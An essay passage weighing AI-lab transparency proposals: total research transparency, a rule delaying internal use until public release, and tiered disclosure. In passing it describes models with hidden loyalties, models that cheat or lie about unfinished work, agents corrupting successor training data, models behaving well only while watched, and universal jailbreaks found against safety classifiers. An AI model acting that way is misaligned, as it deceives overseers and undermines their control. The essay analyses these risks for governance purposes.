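Under total research transparency, scientists could ask about anything and think aloud with anyone from the first day. People could easily check whether a company was following a rule. The rules could also be less precise, since researchers at competing companies would notice if somebody broke the spirit of one. A company would find it harder to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve whoever trained it, before selling it to a government or an army.

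Cotra still calls the proposal "a very tall order", because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited regime built on outside auditing, and says METR's job is to develop a prototype.

Some of what she wants doesn't require total transparency. An evaluator with an employee's access can ask open-ended questions, as METR's staff inside Anthropic presumably now do. But the evaluator still can't discuss the answers with a hundred outside scientists.

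### Releasing a model before using it

Patel proposed his rule in December as an amendment to the waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), during which a laboratory could not use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Under his amendment, the laboratory could use the model this way only after it had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Brinton had suggested a simpler rule in November, under which laboratories could use only publicly released models for their own AI research.

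The imaginary laboratory's staff began using Heron on 16 March, and its general release was on 15 June. If the limited release in April didn't count, Brinton's rule would have barred them from using Heron for AI research until 15 June, and Patel's until 13 September. They could have used it for other work in the meantime.

Laboratories could also continue AI research with an older model during a waiting period, so the rule might not slow them much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of Amodei's waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has voluntarily adopted would delay it by 37 days. The effect was small because the last model a laboratory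 had deployed was only slightly worse than the new one.

Gould and Bostock present this as a weakness, since Amodei had written about the value of gaining a year or two. This is less of a problem for Brinton, who admits that his rule would not slow progress enough by itself and wants it partly so that the public can see what is happening. A rule that sets laboratories back only a few months should also be easier to pass.

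The rule's main attraction is that it would let outsiders use the model. The AI Futures Project, which also wants the public to keep its access to frontier models, considers such access perhaps the most important form of transparency and much more informative than test results. Millions of customers can learn what a model does by using it, and companies can't redact their findings the way they can redact an evaluator's report.

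### Is a model that is unsafe for the public unsafe for research?

Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such models must then be far too dangerous to be allowed to build their successors. If a laboratory's monitors can't catch a user getting help with a biological weapon, he argues, nobody should trust them to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. He compares the laboratory to someone who won't take a dangerous dog to the park but leaves it at home with a baby. In his view, the problems a laboratory has to solve before release are a subset of those it has to solve before letting a model build its successor.

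This argument is convincing for a model that might pursue aims of its own. The employees who told Axios in November that their companies' models couldn't be released safely were worried about cheating and misleading reasoning. A laboratory with those worries has good reason to keep such a model away from the training of its successor.

The case is different if Heron obeys everybody. Suppose one person in a million would use it to attack a hospital. There would be about 100 such people among 100 million customers, but the expected number among 3,000 employees is 0.003. The laboratory could sensibly let its staff use Heron while refusing to sell it, so Patel's claim about subsets is too strong. Resistance to strangers' tricks also matters much less when only employees use the model. An employee with bad intentions could still do more damage than a customer, for instance by tampering with the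 next model.

A laboratory should also find its own staff easier to monitor than its customers, because it can read everything staff do with a model, whereas customers expect some privacy. But laboratories haven't always used this advantage. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, think that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The summer's incidents and the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms suggest the same.

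Internal use may also be too large to watch closely. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

Patel apparently also thinks a trouble-free period in public would be strong evidence that a model was safe for research. AdamYedidia, who found most of his essay very convincing, doubts this, and I think rightly. Customers don't ask a model to prepare its successor's training data. A model that can tell when it is being watched might also behave well for 90 days in public and badly afterwards. The public trial would still reveal more ordinary faults, such as lying about unfinished work.

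A laboratory could be required to explain why it was withholding a model. If it doubted that it could control the model, Patel's ban on internal use would make sense. If it feared only misuse by criminals, the ban would do less good, although the public would still lack information it ought to have.

### Weaker versions and foreign rivals

Patel would give laboratories time to build safeguards and let them make the public version refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that work while American companies waited. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research once the public had Fable, the more restricted version. But outsiders then couldn't test the ability that makes internal use dangerous. A laboratory might also release a version so restricted, or so expensive, that hardly anyone learned anything from it. Regulators would have to decide how similar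 the two versions must be.

*Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives a commercial reason for withholding the best models. Suppose OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train a GPT-9 and take the lead, having spent far less on research. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically, and suspects that companies will use their best models internally and release much weaker ones. Patel's proposed refusals might prevent this use of released models, if competitors couldn't bypass them.

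Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands why Patel wants the rule but fears that its incentives would be "too perverse". Mythos Preview suggests one such incentive. Under Patel's rule, every week that Anthropic held the model back to give defenders time would also have kept it out of the company's own research, so a laboratory under pressure from competitors might give them less. A regulator could exempt such cases, but then every laboratory would ask for an exemption.

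To enforce the rule, inspectors would need access to the laboratories and their logs. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a laboratory used a different model to write its training code.

A foreign laboratory that ignored the rule could start using its best model the day it finished training. Brinton believes that the United States would keep its lead over China anyway, and that the laboratories wouldn't lose much revenue. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would use up a four-month lead. Patel's rule would usually mean a longer wait. Unless China adopted the same rule, whether the United States could wait that long and stay ahead would depend on the size of its lead.

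### Summaries for the public, details for a few

Tiered disclosure would change the least. Charnock and colleagues propose matching each piece of information to an audience, sometimes with a delay. A laboratory might tell auditors immediately that an internal model was a larger relative of one of its products, and tell the public a little later. It might publicly report the kinds of work its models do, but describe the exact steps and how much freedom the models have only to people bound by a confidentiality agreement.

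A restricted audience can safely do some things that the public can't. OpenAI and Anthropic let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of their classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways to defeat them, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on almost any request. The companies then strengthened their safeguards. If they had published the classifiers, criminals might have found the same weaknesses.

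Even modest reports could fill a gap in the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence, including benchmark scores, insufficient for measuring or forecasting how far AI is automating AI research. It recommends collecting indicators more systematically. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and opening more of the research might not entirely solve that problem.

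The restricted tiers spread knowledge less well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra notes that people have tried to set up private sharing of safety evidence between laboratories and found it very difficult. A safety technique described only to a regulator may therefore never reach the other laboratories that need it.

At present, the company mostly decides what counts as sensitive. It knows best which details would help a competitor, but it has the most to gain from hiding an embarrassing one. A government official has less commercial interest but may be too cautious, because people will blame the official for releasing a dangerous detail and seldom notice when a harmless one stays secret. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill would find it hard to overrule the company.

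An independent panel with security clearance could decide instead. The company would have to justify each redaction, and the redaction would lapse after, say, six months unless the panel renewed it. At present, in Cotra's experience, the evaluator has to justify each disclosure.

The other two proposals don't avoid this problem completely. Under total research transparency, somebody would still choose which data and settings went into the opaque database. Under Patel's rule, somebody would decide which abilities to remove from the public version.

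### Secret projects or poor rules

People could agree on every figure from the AI Futures Project and still disagree about its proposal. Suppose the risk of disaster from secret projects rises in proportion to the share of methods that leak. Someone who puts that risk at 5% under filtered transparency should put it at about 7% under total transparency, and should prefer total transparency if better regulation would reduce other risks by more than 2 percentage points. Someone who starts at 30% should expect nearly 43%, and would need a reduction of almost 13 points. Nobody has measured any of these risks, so people decide based on whether they fear foreign governments more than their own government's mistakes.

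They also disagree about how powerful AI will become. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one participant thought nearly the whole dispute depended on whether superintelligence, or even AI that matches people, is real. Another suggested that governments may already have powers comparable to those Plan A would give them. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, it would be foolish to make companies publish their most valuable methods, and summaries would be enough. But safer development is worth losing some trade secrets if superintelligence is a few years away.

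Supporters of Patel's rule have to accept more misuse by strangers in return for a smaller chance that a few companies gain enormous power unobserved. This is partly a question of fairness, because a hospital that criminals attack with a released model suffers the harm while everyone shares the benefit. Tiered disclosure would spare the hospital, but its supporters have to trust officials and evaluators to act on what they see.

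New evidence could change some of these opinions. If investigators found a large secret project built on published methods, the case for keeping methods closed would be much stronger. If officials approved a model on confidential evidence and outside scientists later found an obvious flaw in that evidence, more people would want to open the research.
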